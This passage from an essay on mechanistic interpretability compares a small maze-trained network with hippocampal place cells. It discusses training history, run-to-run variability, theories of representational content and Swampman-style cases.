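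The researcher also controls what the network has experienced. A laboratory rat has already been shaped by its upbringing and its species' history, whereas the four-box network has been trained only on the walks it was given. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) note in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that researchers can measure, repeat and manipulate a language model's training history. This matters because experience alone can determine what kind of cell appears. In a simulation reported in *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells* (Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott, 2007), the simulated animal's movement alone determined whether the model developed place cells, head-direction cells or cells for particular views. The advantage is smaller for the largest commercial models, since outsiders seldom know exactly what the training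 data contained.

Researchers can test a saved network's first encounter with a locked door repeatedly, each time from the same starting point, which they can't do with a rat. But retraining the network from new random weights can give different results. Vakalis found that when a source of information was only just strong enough for the network to pick up, some training runs picked it up and others did not, with the same design and data. One network's map may be a chance result of its starting weights, so claims about a type of network need several training runs.

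Place cells and the four-box network are hardest to compare on whether anything fixes what an internal structure is for. Biologists have to infer the function of place cells, while the network's training objective is written down. But that objective specifies only the answers, so it rewards a correct forecast whether the network gets it from a stored SR or by working through possible walks on a map of the layout. Knowing the objective narrows the possible functions of an internal structure, and the interventions narrow them further by showing which answers depend on that structure.

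### What needs a theory of content

Suppose every test favours the SR. The arrangement reverses when the door is locked and again when it is merely avoided, exceeds the untrained baseline, and controls the network's forecasts but not its answers about distance. The researcher then knows which variable the structure follows and how the network uses it, but still needs a theory of content to decide whether that makes the structure a representation of expected visits and, if so, what would make the representation wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) illustrates the general problem with the question of what makes something a representation of cats rather than of dogs or cat-shaped things.

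Coelho Mollo and Millière think the right theory for artificial networks may differ substantially from those that philosophers developed for animals. They say it should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain how error is possible, identify the states that carry the content, and help to predict the effects of interventions. Because of the last two requirements, experiments can count for or against a theory. If experiments showed that the four-box structure controlled only the forecasts, that would be a reason to doubt a theory which implied that the structure was about the layout.

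Tests on a network cannot settle its target where that target depends on the network's history. Philosophers discuss Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person that comes into existence by chance and so has no past. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Shea accepts that Swampman's inner states would lack settled content at first. Coelho Mollo and Millière reason the same way about a network whose random weights happen to match a trained network's, and no test could distinguish those two networks.

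The same goes for the more ordinary question of whether the network maps the maze or only the text about it. Suppose two networks start with the same weights, and one is trained on walks transcribed from a real maze while the other is trained on walks from a program that draws moves at random according to a table. If the two texts happen to be identical, the trained networks will be too. If what a network represents depends only on what it does now, they represent the same thing. If it also depends on where the training text came from, the first network may have a map of four real boxes, while the second has a map of no place.
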